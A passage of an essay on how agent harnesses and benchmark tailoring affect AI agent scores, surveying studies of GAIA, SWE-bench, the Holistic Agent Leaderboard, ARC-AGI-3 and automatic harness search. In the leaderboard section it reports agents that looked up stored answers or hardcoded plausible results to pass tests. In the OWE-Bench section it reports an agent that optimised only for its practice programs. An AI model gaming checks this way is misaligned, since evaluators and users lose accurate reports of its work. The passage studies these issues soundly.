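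Developers can also train a model to fit such a pipeline. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a paper on a family of reasoning models, used a simplified version of Agentless for SWE-bench Verified and concentrated reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the step that writes the patch. This may well make the model better at repairing code in general. But because the harness organises the work, a high score is weak evidence that the model could organise a repair itself.

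Kapoor and colleagues suggest testing SWE-bench agents on projects in languages other than Python, which would expose any tool or instruction that works only for Python. For GAIA, they suggest questions that require new tools. Since anyone can read GAIA's questions, a builder can see what kinds of files and searches they involve and equip an agent for those.

GAIA's grader compares the agent's answer with a stored one, so instructions about how to word an answer can raise the score too. Such instructions would help on any test graded by matching, but they rarely matter to a human user. Leaving them out can make a capable agent look worse than it is. Zhu and colleagues cite a case in which a grader's unstated assumptions about format lowered measured performance by 5.3%.

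The Holistic Agent Leaderboard compares agents on nine benchmarks, but 11 of its 13 harnesses have results on only one, according to *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026). Six of the 11 have a benchmark's name or abbreviation in their own names. On GAIA, the leaderboard uses one harness that it runs on no other benchmark and a generalist harness that it also runs on seven others. A harness with results on only one benchmark is not necessarily tailored to it, since the 11 include Claude Code, Anthropic's general programming tool. But the leaderboard has no evidence that most of its harnesses' performance transfers to other benchmarks.

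### How honest error analysis leads to tailoring

Builders can produce an agent like STeP without intending to game a test. Suppose a team runs a web agent on all the tasks of a public benchmark and reads the logs of its failures. Several map searches failed because the site does not recognise "CMU", so someone adds an instruction to leave those letters out. The score goes up when the team runs the tasks again, so the team keeps the instruction and turns to the next most common failure.

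Repeating these steps fits the agent to the benchmark, even though each step is good engineering. The team writes instructions only for problems that occur in these tasks, however rare those problems are elsewhere. A broad rule, such as trying the full name when an abbreviation fails, gains no more points than the narrow rule about CMU, which is easier to write and may work more reliably. Rules that would do harm elsewhere don't lower the score, because the benchmark contains no task on which they fail. The team also keeps some useless rules because the score happened to rise when they were added.

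Sodhi and colleagues saw that earlier agents often failed because they could not navigate a website, and their "natural first solution" was to add instructions and examples to the prompt. SWE-agent's builders tuned on practice tasks instead of the test itself, which reduced the risk of fitting the agent to it.

*Moving Generality from Model to Modeler* (2026), a study of agents that build models for monitoring machinery, argues that AI tools have cut the time needed to try one more component from weeks to minutes, so sooner or later some combination will do better on a researcher's own test data. The study uses "overfitting" only for tuning a model to the data that will be used to judge it. It does not object to specialisation, and its own agents build a separate model for each machine.

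Agents can also tune their work to the cases they practice on when they do the engineering themselves. *OWE-Bench* (2026) gives agents long engineering projects, with practice cases for development and hidden cases for the final score. On a project to speed up MicroPython, a compact version of Python, the agent built shortcuts for individual practice programs instead of improving the core of the system, and it measured speed only on those programs. The researchers read the failed attempts on the seven projects where practice scores were the worst guide to which attempt was best. In five of those projects, the main failure was that the agent had not tested its work on cases like the hidden ones.

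Reading the attempts was useful because a lower score on hidden cases does not prove overfitting. The hidden set may be harder, like the rebuilt ImageNet test. On a project to design multistorey buildings, the researchers checked for a difference in difficulty by scoring the best-known designs on both sets. The agents' scores fell by 0.107 more than those designs' scores on the benchmark's reward scale (95% confidence interval 0.019 to 0.187). But about half of that difference was related to building size, which counted for more in the hidden set.

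### How many benchmarks guard against it

Kapoor and colleagues place most of the responsibility for preventing shortcuts on benchmark creators, since it is easier to design one test without shortcuts than to inspect every agent that takes it. In the survey described earlier, they gave a passing grade to Mind2Web, a set of tasks on many websites, because it holds out two whole categories of site for testing. AlfWorld, a simulation of household chores, did not pass because it holds out rooms but no types of chore.

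In 2025, Kapoor and colleagues published an expanded version of the survey:

| Intended generality | Suitable hold-out, 2024 | Suitable hold-out, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution-specific | 1 of 1 | 1 of 2 |
| Task-specific | 3 of 6 | 4 of 10 |
| Domain-general | 1 of 8 | 3 of 18 |
| General-purpose | 0 of 2 | 0 of 3 |
| All benchmarks | 5 of 17 (29%) | 8 of 33 (24%) |
| No hold-out and no plan for one | 7 of 17 (41%) | 17 of 33 (52%) |

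If the original 17 benchmarks kept their ratings, only 3 of the 16 added ones had a suitable hold-out. The larger survey is therefore no more encouraging than the first. It may not reflect a trend, because neither list is a random sample. The researchers drew on existing collections of benchmarks and on others they happened to know.

The survey also cannot establish how common tailoring is. A missing hold-out shows only that builders could have tailored an agent without anyone noticing. Case studies cannot establish it either, because the agents people choose to inspect are not typical. STeP, for example, attracted attention because it was far ahead of its rivals. And outsiders cannot inspect an agent whose code is secret.

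Later reviews found similar weaknesses. Zhu and colleagues assessed ten popular agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench, WebArena and GAIA, and found that none met all of their reporting criteria, which include measures against contamination. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) reviewed ten benchmarks for agents that operate software through a screen, checking whether each varied features such as the data, the software's appearance and the starting screen. Only one varied several of these independently, four did so in part, and five, including OSWorld, did not.

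D'Oro and colleagues built something close to the lookup table that Kapoor and colleagues had imagined. They recorded the clicks and keystrokes from a frontier model's successful attempts, then replayed them with a script that takes no input from the screen. On OSWorld, the script scored 71.1% and the model scored 70.6%. On MobileWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, the script scored 41.5% and the model scored 32.7%.

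A script can outscore the model it copies because it needs only one recorded success per task. If a model solves a task 30% of the time, there is an 83% chance (1 − 0.7^5) that at least one of five recorded attempts succeeds, and the script can then repeat that success every time. D'Oro and colleagues proved that, when tasks always start in the same state and respond the same way to the same actions, the script's expected score equals the model's chance of succeeding at least once in the recorded attempts. On their benchmark, DigiWorld, which varies the data, appearance and starting screen, the script scored 6.9% and the model 45.7%.

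Nobody suggests that leading agents are replay scripts, and D'Oro and colleagues accept that the older benchmarks contain carefully designed tasks that test real abilities. They propose varying the conditions of each task. *ARC-AGI-3* goes further by making its private games deliberately different from its public ones.

Some developers now separate training tasks from test tasks themselves when a benchmark does not. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) describes a web agent trained on data that its developers generated on WebArena's sites. They tested it on 381 WebArena tasks that other people had written and that were not in its training data, and on four other benchmarks. Two of those four use ServiceNow, a business platform unlike any of the sites in its training.

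## Experiments that change the harness and keep the model

To measure how many points a harness is worth, researchers run the same model on the same tasks in different harnesses.

In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises. The builders of three agents, LATS, LDB and Reflexion, had reported high scores and credited the agents' elaborate methods, such as searching through a tree of possible programs. Kapoor and colleagues compared these agents with a method that takes only a few lines to write. It runs the model's program on the example tests in the exercise and, if the program fails, asks the model again, up to five times, with slightly more randomness each time. The best of the three agents was not significantly more accurate than this simple method. Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more to run, and LATS over 50 times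 more.

Much of the complex agents' gain over a single attempt therefore probably came from trying more than once. This result may not hold for tasks like GAIA's, which often require web searches that a model cannot make without a harness.

### Three harnesses on GAIA

Starace ran five models in three harnesses on 139 GAIA questions, 53 from the easiest level and 86 from the middle one, with three attempts at each question. In the first harness, ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and acting. In the second, the same model acts as a planner, an actor that uses the tools, and a rater that reviews progress. In the third, the model writes a full plan without access to tools and then carries it out. All three are general designs, so the differences between them show how much the choice of harness can matter, but they don't measure how much tailoring adds.

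The table shows the gap between each model's best and worst harness, in percentage points. A fault in the connection to Anthropic's models caused some attempts to fail, mostly in the second and third harnesses. The first two columns exclude those attempts, and the last column counts them as wrong.

| Model | Easiest level | Middle level | Middle level, failed attempts counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
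| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

Opus had the largest gap, scoring 56% with ReAct and 84% with the three roles. Counting the failed attempts as wrong halves the gap to 14 points, but this understates it, since the model never got to finish those attempts. Leaving them out may overstate the gap, because the fault arose when the agent fetched web pages, so the lost attempts may have been harder than average. The true gap is probably between 14 and 28 points.

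Some of the smaller gaps may be luck, since three equally good harnesses would rarely score the same. At 80% accuracy, chance alone would produce a gap of about four points on the middle level and five on the easiest if all questions were equally hard, and smaller gaps if they were not. Gaps of 3 to 6 points are therefore weak evidence that the harness mattered, but chance cannot explain gaps of over 20.

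Before collecting data, Starace publicly registered a prediction that stronger models would depend less on the harness. Among Anthropic's three models, this held on the easiest questions, where the gap between harnesses fell from 25 points for the weakest model to 3 for the strongest. Strong models have little room for a gap there, since the top scores are near 85%. The prediction failed on the middle level, where the strongest of the three had the largest gap. The scores of GPT-5.5, another leading model, barely changed with the harness on either level, so a model's developer seems to matter as much as its strength.

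The study has other limits. The ReAct harness kept its original tools, which included a full web browser but no text editor, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor. Any comparison with ReAct, including the 28 points, so mixes the effect of the tools with that of the design. The clearest differences between the other two harnesses, which had identical tools, were smaller. On the middle level, for example, Gemini scored 86% with the plan-first harness and 75% with the three roles. Only 5,907 of the planned 6,255 attempts finished. Starace also switched off the models' built-in reasoning modes to save money, and a harness that makes the model plan may add less when the model already reasons at length by itself.

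### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* is a larger study, with 21,730 attempts at tasks by nine models on nine benchmarks, and cost about $40,000. Kapoor, Stroebl and their colleagues found that earlier work had run four or more of these models in the same harness on only two of the nine benchmarks. Most published comparisons of the models had therefore also compared different harnesses.

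The researchers ran the same models on two benchmarks, using both a specialist harness made for that kind of task and a generalist harness that kept the same prompts and tools on every benchmark. CORE-Bench Hard has 45 tasks in which the agent must reproduce the results of a scientific paper from its code. SWE-bench Verified Mini has 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and its specialist harness was SWE-agent. Some models ran at two reasoning settings, which made 12 comparisons on each benchmark. The specialist harness scored higher in 9 of the 12 on CORE-Bench Hard and in 11 of the 12 on SWE-bench Verified Mini.

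The advantage varied greatly by benchmark and model. Over the 12 comparisons, the specialist harness averaged 26% on CORE-Bench, against 22% for the generalist, and 42% on SWE-bench, against 15%. Claude Opus 4.1 solved 54% of the SWE-bench tasks with SWE-agent and 42% with the generalist harness. OpenAI's o3 solved 46% with SWE-agent and none with the generalist.

SWE-agent's lead over the generalist harness was 46 points with o3 and only 12 with Opus, probably because the generalist harness worked badly with o3, not because SWE-agent's knowledge of software repair helped o3 so much more. In the generalist harness, the model takes every action by writing Python code, and a model that handles this poorly will fail whatever it knows about bugs. Part of SWE-agent's average lead of 27 points therefore probably comes from the weakness of the generalist harness. The figures are also rough, since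 the researchers could afford only one run for most combinations and each SWE-bench task is worth two points.

The team also had a language model search the logs for particular kinds of behaviour, and checked a sample of the results by hand. Some agents had scored points without doing the work. On AssistantBench, a set of web research questions, agents found the stored answer online in eight cases, either in the published dataset or in a paper. On CORE-Bench and on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests.

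The official code for TAU-bench, a customer service benchmark, comes with an agent whose prompt includes worked examples. Some of these were tasks from the test itself, so the harness contained some of the test's answers, apparently by accident. The team had already spent about $1,000 running this agent and discarded all of its results. The scores alone had not revealed the leak.

Other problems had lowered scores. In roughly 40% of failed attempts on AssistantBench, SciCode and CORE-Bench, the agent hit at least one obstacle outside its control, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. Agents on AssistantBench are supposed to return a blank answer if they cannot find the information, but the harness's instructions gave a different way to mark an answer as unsuccessful. Some models then submitted an explanation of why they were abstaining, which the grader marked as wrong. The researchers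 did not rerun the failed attempts with the problems fixed, so they could not tell how many would have succeeded.

### How much harnesses matter beside models

*Just a Wrapper?* (Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, 2026) used the leaderboard's public data to estimate whether the model or the harness accounts for more of the variation in scores. Harnesses differ in cost, and most ran on only one benchmark, so a high score could reflect an easy test rather than a good harness. To account for this, the researchers first predicted each score from the benchmark and the price of the run, which explained about half of the variation (an adjusted R² of 0.519). Adding the harness's identity then improved the prediction more than adding the model's.

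They also compared the cost of reaching the same accuracy. In the most extreme cases, a specialist harness cost about one hundredth as much as the generalist. They estimate that the price of a given level of AI performance falls about tenfold per year, so a saving that large is worth roughly two years of progress. Most specialist harnesses raised accuracy, though some did so only by using far more tokens. On GAIA, switching to the specialist harness helped some models and hurt others.

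Gundlach and colleagues call this a first pass and warn that the specialist harnesses may be overfitted to their benchmarks. They measure nearly every gain against the leaderboard's generalist harness, and o3's results suggest that some models could hardly use it. The gains would have been smaller against a better generalist harness. Many of the specialist harnesses are also fairly general in design, so the gains do not measure the effect of tailoring alone.

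Other analyses disagree about whether the model or the harness matters more. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* uses a larger version of the same leaderboard's data, with 54 model settings and 13 harnesses, and finds it about equally likely that models or harnesses differ more in overall performance. But it estimates an 84% probability that harnesses vary more than models in which tasks suit them. Changing the harness can therefore change which tasks an agent solves while leaving its total score about the same. Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, describes a comparison by Bandel and colleagues of five general-purpose agent designs, each with five models on six benchmarks. Among closed models, the choice of model explained more of the variation than the agent design did.

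These results need not conflict, because the share of variation that each factor explains depends on which models and harnesses the researchers test. The harness will seem to matter most if the models are similar and one harness hardly works, while the model will seem to matter most if the harnesses are all well made and some models are much stronger than others. So no single percentage can describe how much of agents' progress comes from harnesses.

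Leaderboard data also do not show which part of a harness affects the score. Researchers can find out by testing every combination of parts. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) describes such a test, with four settings for the information available to the agent, three for reasoning, four for verification, three budgets and three models, or 432 combinations for each task. The agent can also call a specialist model. On one task the specialist does worse than the agent's own model, so a harness that always used the specialist would help on some tasks and do harm on that one.

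### One harness for several domains

If specialisation accounts for much of agents' scores, a single general harness should do clearly worse than specialists on the benchmarks those specialists were built for. Soni, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents with Multimodal Browsing are Generalist Problem Solvers*, tested this with OpenHands-Versa, which adds three tools to the programming agent OpenHands: a browser that shows the model screenshots, a web search tool, and a viewer for files such as PDFs and slides. They ran this one agent on GAIA, on SWE-bench Multimodal, which has bug reports with images for JavaScript projects, and on The Agent Company, which simulates office work at a software firm.

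In the paper's main comparison, OpenHands-Versa beats the best earlier agent on GAIA by 1.3 points and the best earlier agents on the other two benchmarks by 9.1 points each. These margins owe something to newer models. The fairer comparisons use the same model on both sides:

| Benchmark | Model | Other agent | Its score | OpenHands-Versa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | TapeAgents | 47.2% | 51.2% |
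| SWE-bench Multimodal | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Agentless-Lite | 25.3% | 27.7% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-agent | 12.2% | 27.7% |
| The Agent Company | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | OpenHands | 26.3% | 30.9% |

With single runs on between 175 and 517 tasks, differences of two to five points could easily be chance. The table therefore supports the claim that one general agent can match specialists, but not that it beats them. This means a builder doesn't have to give up generality to get a competitive score. It also complicates the leaderboard's finding that specialists beat a generalist in 20 of 24 comparisons. How much an agent's score suffers from being general seems to depend heavily on how good the general harness is.

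Most of the specialist agents could not attempt the other benchmarks. SWE-agent has no web browser, and the agents built for GAIA generally could not edit a project's files or write code in any language but Python. Soni and colleagues did test one specialist, OWL, on another benchmark. OWL is a system of several cooperating agents, and it had tools for searching Wikipedia and archived web pages, which many GAIA questions call for. It scored 58% on GAIA's public questions but completed 4% of the tasks on The Agent Company.

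That fall exaggerates how badly OWL transfers. OWL ran on GPT-4o and o3-mini, which were weaker than the models behind OpenHands-Versa's results, and The Agent Company is a harder test. Even the original OpenHands agent, which is better suited to such work, completed only 8.6% of the tasks with GPT-4o. OWL's harness may have roughly halved its score there, but that does not account for a 54-point fall.

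OpenHands-Versa is also fitted to its benchmarks in some ways. GAIA requires exact-match answers, so a separate model call converts the agent's last message into the required form. Soni and colleagues found that the score on GAIA's public questions varied from 57% to 64% with the choice of search provider, a larger gap than the agent's six-point lead over OWL on the same questions. They also chose the tools with these three domains in mind, so the results do not show how well the agent would do in other domains.

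A benchmark can also help an agent by offering it only the tools it needs. Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, measured this effect with General AgentBench, which has 496 tasks from seven benchmarks of search, coding, reasoning and tool use. They ran ten models in two conditions. In one, the agent had only the tools for the kind of task at hand. In the other, it had one long list of tools for every domain and had to work out what the task required.

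By the paper's averages, scores fell by 7.0% to 31.2% of their original value. GPT-5's score fell from 60.9% to 47.1%, and on one set of customer service tasks it fell from 60% to 32%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell least. The paper puts its drop at 7.0%, but its average over the seven benchmarks fell only from 48.4% to 48.0%, which is less than 1%.

Some models even improved on search tasks, because they found useful tools that belonged to other domains. For example, one agent that was asked about a particular AI model queried a catalogue of models instead of searching the web. Li and colleagues' results suggest that scores from single-domain tests overstate how well most of these agents would handle requests that aren't sorted by domain. The results do not show whether the agents failed to recognise the kind of task or coped badly with a long list of tools. If the list was the problem,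 a harness that selects a few likely tools for each request might recover much of the lost performance.

### Deploying one harness unchanged

Rodionov ran an agent with the same code, prompts and tools on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, 106 labyrinths from the AGI Maze benchmark, and the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. The agent is built on Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and receives only a description of each environment. With the strongest models it solved about 84% to 87% of the Terminal-Bench tasks, so a harness can score highly on a benchmark without being tailored to it.

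Rodionov then changed one instruction. Instead of being told to keep working until it had finished, the agent was told to stop and report whenever it met a problem or was unsure. No person read these reports, and a script responded by reminding the agent of its goal and telling it to carry on.

Rodionov developed this change on ARC-AGI-3, where it raised the average score by 1.4 to 7.3 points, depending on the model and its reasoning setting. The new instruction also helped in seven of eight comparisons on AGI Maze, by up to 5.2 points, although this is a different kind of game and Rodionov had not used it to choose the change. On Terminal-Bench, the differences ranged from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 2.3, with no consistent direction, so there is no sign that the improvement transferred to command-line work.

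To see what specialisation would add, Rodionov also ran two harnesses made for ARC-AGI-3. One was the general agent with the new instruction, plus a script that restarted a lost game. The other, an agent from an earlier study, also sorted its records by level and required the model to keep a written account of how the game worked. Neither harness gave the model any extra facts about the games.

| Model and reasoning setting | General agent | With the new instruction | With scripted restarts as well | Agent made for ARC-AGI-3 |
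|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6% | 34.9% | 45.9% | 53.2% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.5% | 52.4% | 61.4% | 71.1% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, extra high | 70.8% | 77.3% | 84.6% | 92.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, maximum | 89.6% | 91.0% | 93.3% | 97.9% |

The model mattered more than the harness here. The general agent scored 62 points higher with the strongest model setting than with the weakest, while replacing it with the specialised agent added 8 to 26 points.

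The specialised agent's lead over the general agent with the new instruction shrank from 18 points at the weakest setting to 7 at the strongest, where the general agent already scored 91% and had only 9 points left to gain. The specialised harness removed 28% of the general agent's shortfall at the weakest setting and 76% at the strongest. This result and Starace's failed prediction both suggest that better models do not automatically make the harness irrelevant.

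The specialised agent also used more computation, almost seven times as much as the original general agent at the weakest setting, so some of its lead may come from that rather than from better organisation. All of these scores come from public games, which builders can study, so they don't directly measure performance on the private games.

### Models that suit one harness

Many of the largest differences in these experiments depend on which model is paired with which harness. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard used two harnesses, SeeAct and Browser-Use, on Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on live websites. GPT-5 scored 42% with SeeAct and 32% with Browser-Use, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored 37% and 40%, respectively. Which of the two models ranks higher therefore depends on the harness.

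A model may work well in a harness because it was trained there. Gundlach and colleagues note that Anthropic can train Claude inside Claude Code and adjust both together, which outsiders cannot easily copy. Claude models did exceptionally well with Claude Code on CORE-Bench, but the researchers say they cannot tell from their data whether joint training was the reason, since Claude Code may just be a good harness. A direct test would train copies of one model on the tools and format of two harnesses and run each copy in both. If each copy did clearly better in its own harness, part of its score would reflect familiarity with that harness.

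A harness can also suit a model's habits without any joint training. When Soni and colleagues ran GPT-5 in OpenHands-Versa, it scored 67% on GAIA, 16 points above Claude Sonnet 4. But on The Agent Company, GPT-5 completed only 26% of the tasks, while Sonnet completed 33%. To save space, the harness keeps only the latest page from the browser. The Claude models tended to write their findings in short notes that stayed in the record. GPT-5 often put its findings in its private reasoning, which the harness dropped after each step, so it repeated the same subtasks until it ran out of steps. The researchers suspect this explains the low score but did not test a fix.

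Pairings like this make it harder to judge models trained for one benchmark's harness, such as the one that Pi and colleagues trained on the prompt format of Terminal-Bench's reference harness. If such a model does badly elsewhere, it may have learned only the format, or it may have learned skills that it doesn't show in an unfamiliar harness.

### The case for eliciting all a model can do

The best defence of tailored harnesses is that a harness may hide a model's ability. Pimpale and colleagues (2025), whose figures Starace cites, report that the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. Dismissing the extra 29 points as an artefact of the harness would have badly underestimated what people could already do with that model.

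Underestimates are most serious in tests for dangerous abilities. A laboratory might use a simple harness to test whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, and release the model when it fails. Attackers then have months to build better harnesses tailored to the task, and they need only one that works. A harness costs far less to build than a model, and anyone can improve it after the model's release, so a safety test has to estimate what the model could do in the best harness that someone might plausibly make, including one tailored to the task.

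Running every model in one minimal harness avoids unequal effort between developers, but it still favours the models that happen to suit that harness. In the leaderboard's generalist harness, o3 appeared unable to repair any software. Gundlach and colleagues recommend measuring a system's maximum ability by running it in several harnesses and taking the best result. For this reason, METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete, treats its published figures as reasonable lower bounds.

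The harness may matter less for some kinds of test. Starace cites a study of six leading models by Gringras (2026), which found that the harness had little effect on safety benchmarks when the question format stayed the same. But a tester cannot know in advance whether the harness will matter as little when testing a particular dangerous ability.

This defence shows that effort on a harness is legitimate and often necessary, but not that the result generalises. A harness that contains the answers elicits nothing from the model, as with the TAU-bench agent. Taking the best of several harnesses also brings back the selection effect described earlier, so the best one needs a second test on held-out tasks. Comparisons between models mean little unless the effort on their harnesses is equal. According to Starace, METR spent two to three weeks of engineering on the harness for two of its models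 and less on the others. That is reasonable for finding lower bounds, but some of the apparent difference between models may come from unequal preparation.

### What a score from a fitted harness supports

A tailored score can be good evidence for one claim and almost worthless for another:

| Claim | Does the score support it? |
|---|---|
| The agent can solve these tasks | Yes, if the grading is sound |
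| The model can do this kind of task with the right help | Yes, as a minimum, if the harness contains no answers and the score holds up on held-out tasks |
| This model is better than another | Only if both had equally good harnesses |
| The model cannot do the tasks it failed | No, because a better harness might succeed |
| The agent will work in another domain | No, someone has to run the same agent there |

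Claims about progress over time are the easiest to get wrong. When a leaderboard's top score rises from 33% to 62%, the models may not have improved at all, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results show that a change of harness alone can produce a rise that large. People can still do more with AI than before, and the reason doesn't matter to a company with bugs to fix. But to attribute the rise to better models, researchers would have to run old and new models in equally good harnesses. To call it progress in general capability, they would also have to find similar gains in domains that the harness's builders had not worked on.

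## Experiments with automatic harness search

Outsiders rarely know which tasks shaped an agent, because nobody records everything its builders saw and tried. When a program rewrites the harness, researchers can control exactly which tasks it uses. Many such programs appeared in 2026, and tests of them give some of the most direct measurements of how much of the gain from tuning transfers.

### How a search works

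A search starts from an initial harness, often no more than a short prompt and a command line, and repeats five steps:

1. The agent attempts the development tasks with the current harness.
2. The program saves each task's score and its trace, a full log of the model's messages, its commands and their results.
3. A language model, called the proposer, reads these records, looks for the causes of failures, and edits the harness's prompts or code.
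4. The agent attempts the tasks again with the edited harness.
5. The program decides which version to keep, usually by score, and begins the next round.

The agent's model stays the same throughout.

*Meta-Harness* (2026) describes a search that several later studies use for comparison. The search stores the code, scores and traces of every harness it has tried, and the proposer can open any of them instead of relying on a summary or the latest version. A score alone rarely explains a failure, because a small change to the agent's memory, for example, can affect its behaviour many steps later.

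Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *TransHarness* that Meta-Harness searched for coding harnesses and evaluated them on the same Terminal-Bench tasks. A higher final score could mean that the proposer had found a better design. But the proposer could also have learned facts about those particular tasks from the traces, or the winning version could have been the luckiest of many. Repeated runs can show whether the winner was lucky, but held-out tasks are needed to tell whether its design is better or just fitted to the search tasks.

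### Searching compared with retrying

A search also makes many attempts at each task. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked whether the same number of attempts would help as much without any change to the harness. They used three models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a revision that repairs 28 of the benchmark's 89 tasks. They searched with Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE), but switched off the component that normally looks up harnesses other people have already tuned for the benchmark, so that the search could not borrow from them.

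Each method had up to five attempts per task. In one condition, the agent never saw test results and had to settle on a final answer by itself. In the other, it saw the results, and a task counted as solved if any attempt passed. The table gives averages over the three models.

| Method | Final answer correct, no test results | Solved at least once, with test results |
|---|---|---|
| Initial harness, one attempt | 68.2% | 67.6% |
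| Initial harness, five separate attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Initial harness, five attempts that each revise the last | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Harness search across all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Harness rewritten for each task separately | 71.8% | 85.6% |

Without test results, the search did no better than leaving the harness unchanged. With them, it solved three points fewer tasks than five plain attempts, mostly because of the weakest model, GPT-5.4 mini. With GPT-5.4, the search solved 89.3% of tasks, compared with 87.1% for five plain attempts. The search therefore showed no clear benefit over extra attempts, but it was not consistently worse.

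Wang and colleagues also compare the evolved harness's pass@1 of 69.7% with a score of 82.0% for five separate attempts. This comparison favors the separate attempts, because a task counts as solved if any of the five passes the tests, while the evolved harness is scored on only one attempt.

Retrying is also less practical on a new task, because the user usually has no tests to choose among the attempts and has to pay for the extra ones every time. Searching for a better harness could still be worth its cost if the gains carried over to later tasks.

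### Held-out tasks and the adaptation gap

Wang and colleagues split the 89 tasks into 45 for the search, 10 for choosing among the resulting harnesses, and 34 for the final test. On those 34, the three models averaged 63.2% with both the initial harness and the evolved one. With the evolved harness, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 scored the same, and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4 points.

The researchers take this as a sign of severe overfitting, but their data support a weaker conclusion. When the search used all 89 tasks, it raised the single-attempt score by only 2.1 points, so there was little gain to lose. Ten tasks are also too few to choose a harness reliably, since each counts for ten points of the score. The test could have missed a real improvement, too. With 34 tasks, three models and two runs, chance would typically shift the difference between the two averages by nearly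 5 points if all tasks were equally hard, and by perhaps half that with a realistic mix of difficulty.

Harness search may have little room to improve scores on Terminal-Bench. Wang and colleagues suggest that a command line and a basic prompt are enough for most of the tasks these models can solve, and that the remaining failures may come from the models themselves.

A study with more to lose comes from Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, who also give the adaptation gap its formal definition. Let D(H) be a harness's average score on the development tasks and T(H) its average on the held-out tasks. If H₀ is the initial harness and Hₜ the harness after t revisions, the gap is

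Gₜ = [D(Hₜ) − D(H₀)] − [T(Hₜ) − T(H₀)].

Subtracting the initial scores keeps a harder set of held-out tasks from looking like overfitting.

Lehmann and Vahdati had models write harnesses for ARC-AGI-3 from an almost empty folder. Each model then revised its harness twice, each time after receiving the harness's traces, scores and costs on five development games. The researchers ran every version on those five games and on twenty others that had no influence on the revisions. They made three independent attempts with each of nine combinations of model and reasoning setting, which produced 27 lineages of one original harness and two revisions each.

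| | Initial score | Gain after two revisions | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five development games | 26.13 | 8.42 | |
| Twenty held-out games | 24.54 | 2.80 | −1.44 to 7.35 |
| Adaptation gap | | 5.62 | 1.78 to 9.77 |

The two sets of games began at almost the same score, so the gap opened during the revisions. Scores on the held-out games rose about a third as much as scores on the development games, and the interval for the average held-out gain includes zero. The gap's existence is more certain than its size, which ranges from 3.02 to 7.84 points depending on which of the five development games the researchers leave out. Excluding games with technical interruptions gives an interval for the gap that just touches zero.

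Individual lineages varied widely around these averages. Counting any change, however small, 15 improved on the held-out games and 12 got worse. Many of these changes are small enough to be noise, since ten runs of one unchanged harness had a standard deviation of 4 points. Others are real, because when the researchers repeated the measurements for a few lineages, one still gained about 31 points and another still lost about 17.

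Part of the trouble was that the models changed something in all 54 revisions, although the instructions allowed them to keep the existing version. Lehmann and Vahdati later calculated that keeping the version with the best development score in each lineage would have given a held-out gain of 4.53 points, with an interval of 0.81 to 8.68. They thought of this rule after the experiment, so it needs a fresh test, but it is a useful corrective to the theory because choosing by development score can throw out revisions that broke something, even though it also inflates that score.

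Other work they summarise is consistent with this. Ursekar and colleagues (2026) built HarnessOpt-Bench, a benchmark that tests how well models improve harnesses, and found that the best validation score during a search is usually higher than the chosen harness's score on the final test. In one experiment with SEAGym, another benchmark for self-improving agents, the program completed 39 of 40 updates, but success on the test tasks fell by 14.5 points.

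### Adapting to one game at a time

Wang and colleagues found that harness editing could help a great deal on the same ARC-AGI-3 games. They let the agent edit its harness separately for each game as it played, instead of looking for one harness that would work on many games. The agent started from a visual harness that people had already engineered carefully.

With Claude Opus 4.8, the average score over the 25 public games rose from 43.3 with a fixed harness to 77.5 when the agent could edit its memory, tools and instructions. With GPT-5.6 Terra, it rose from 21.1 to 38.2. The fixed and editable versions had the same budget of 2,000 actions. The agents wrote small tools, including one for comparing successive screens. In one game, this raised GPT-5.6 Terra's score from 11.8 to a perfect 100. With Opus, the score rose in 19 games, stayed the same in two and fell in four.

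The advantage was smaller on five longer strategy and dungeon games from the EdgeBench benchmark, where the agents had 12 hours each. Claude Opus 4.8's score rose from 48.3 to 54.7 and GPT-5.4's from 45.9 to 49.8, though GPT-5.4 did better in only three of the five games.

These results are compatible with the small held-out gains, because a harness rewritten during one game only has to work in that game. The games also gave frequent feedback and left plenty of room for improvement, unlike the terminal tasks. The results do show that fitting a harness closely to a task can be part of solving it. When the agent does the fitting itself, within the budget for that task, its score reflects an ability to adapt that it could use again on the next unfamiliar game. The score is not evidence of that ability if a search fitted the harness to the same tasks beforehand.

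### When a change helps more than it harms

An edit that rescues some failed tasks can also spoil tasks that the agent used to solve. Xia and colleagues turn this into a simple condition. Suppose the base harness succeeds in a fraction p of its runs. Of the 1 − p that fail, the new harness rescues a fraction r, which adds (1 − p)r to the score. Of the p that succeed, it spoils a fraction q, which costs pq. So

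gain = (1 − p)r − pq,

and the gain is positive only if q is less than r(1 − p)/p.

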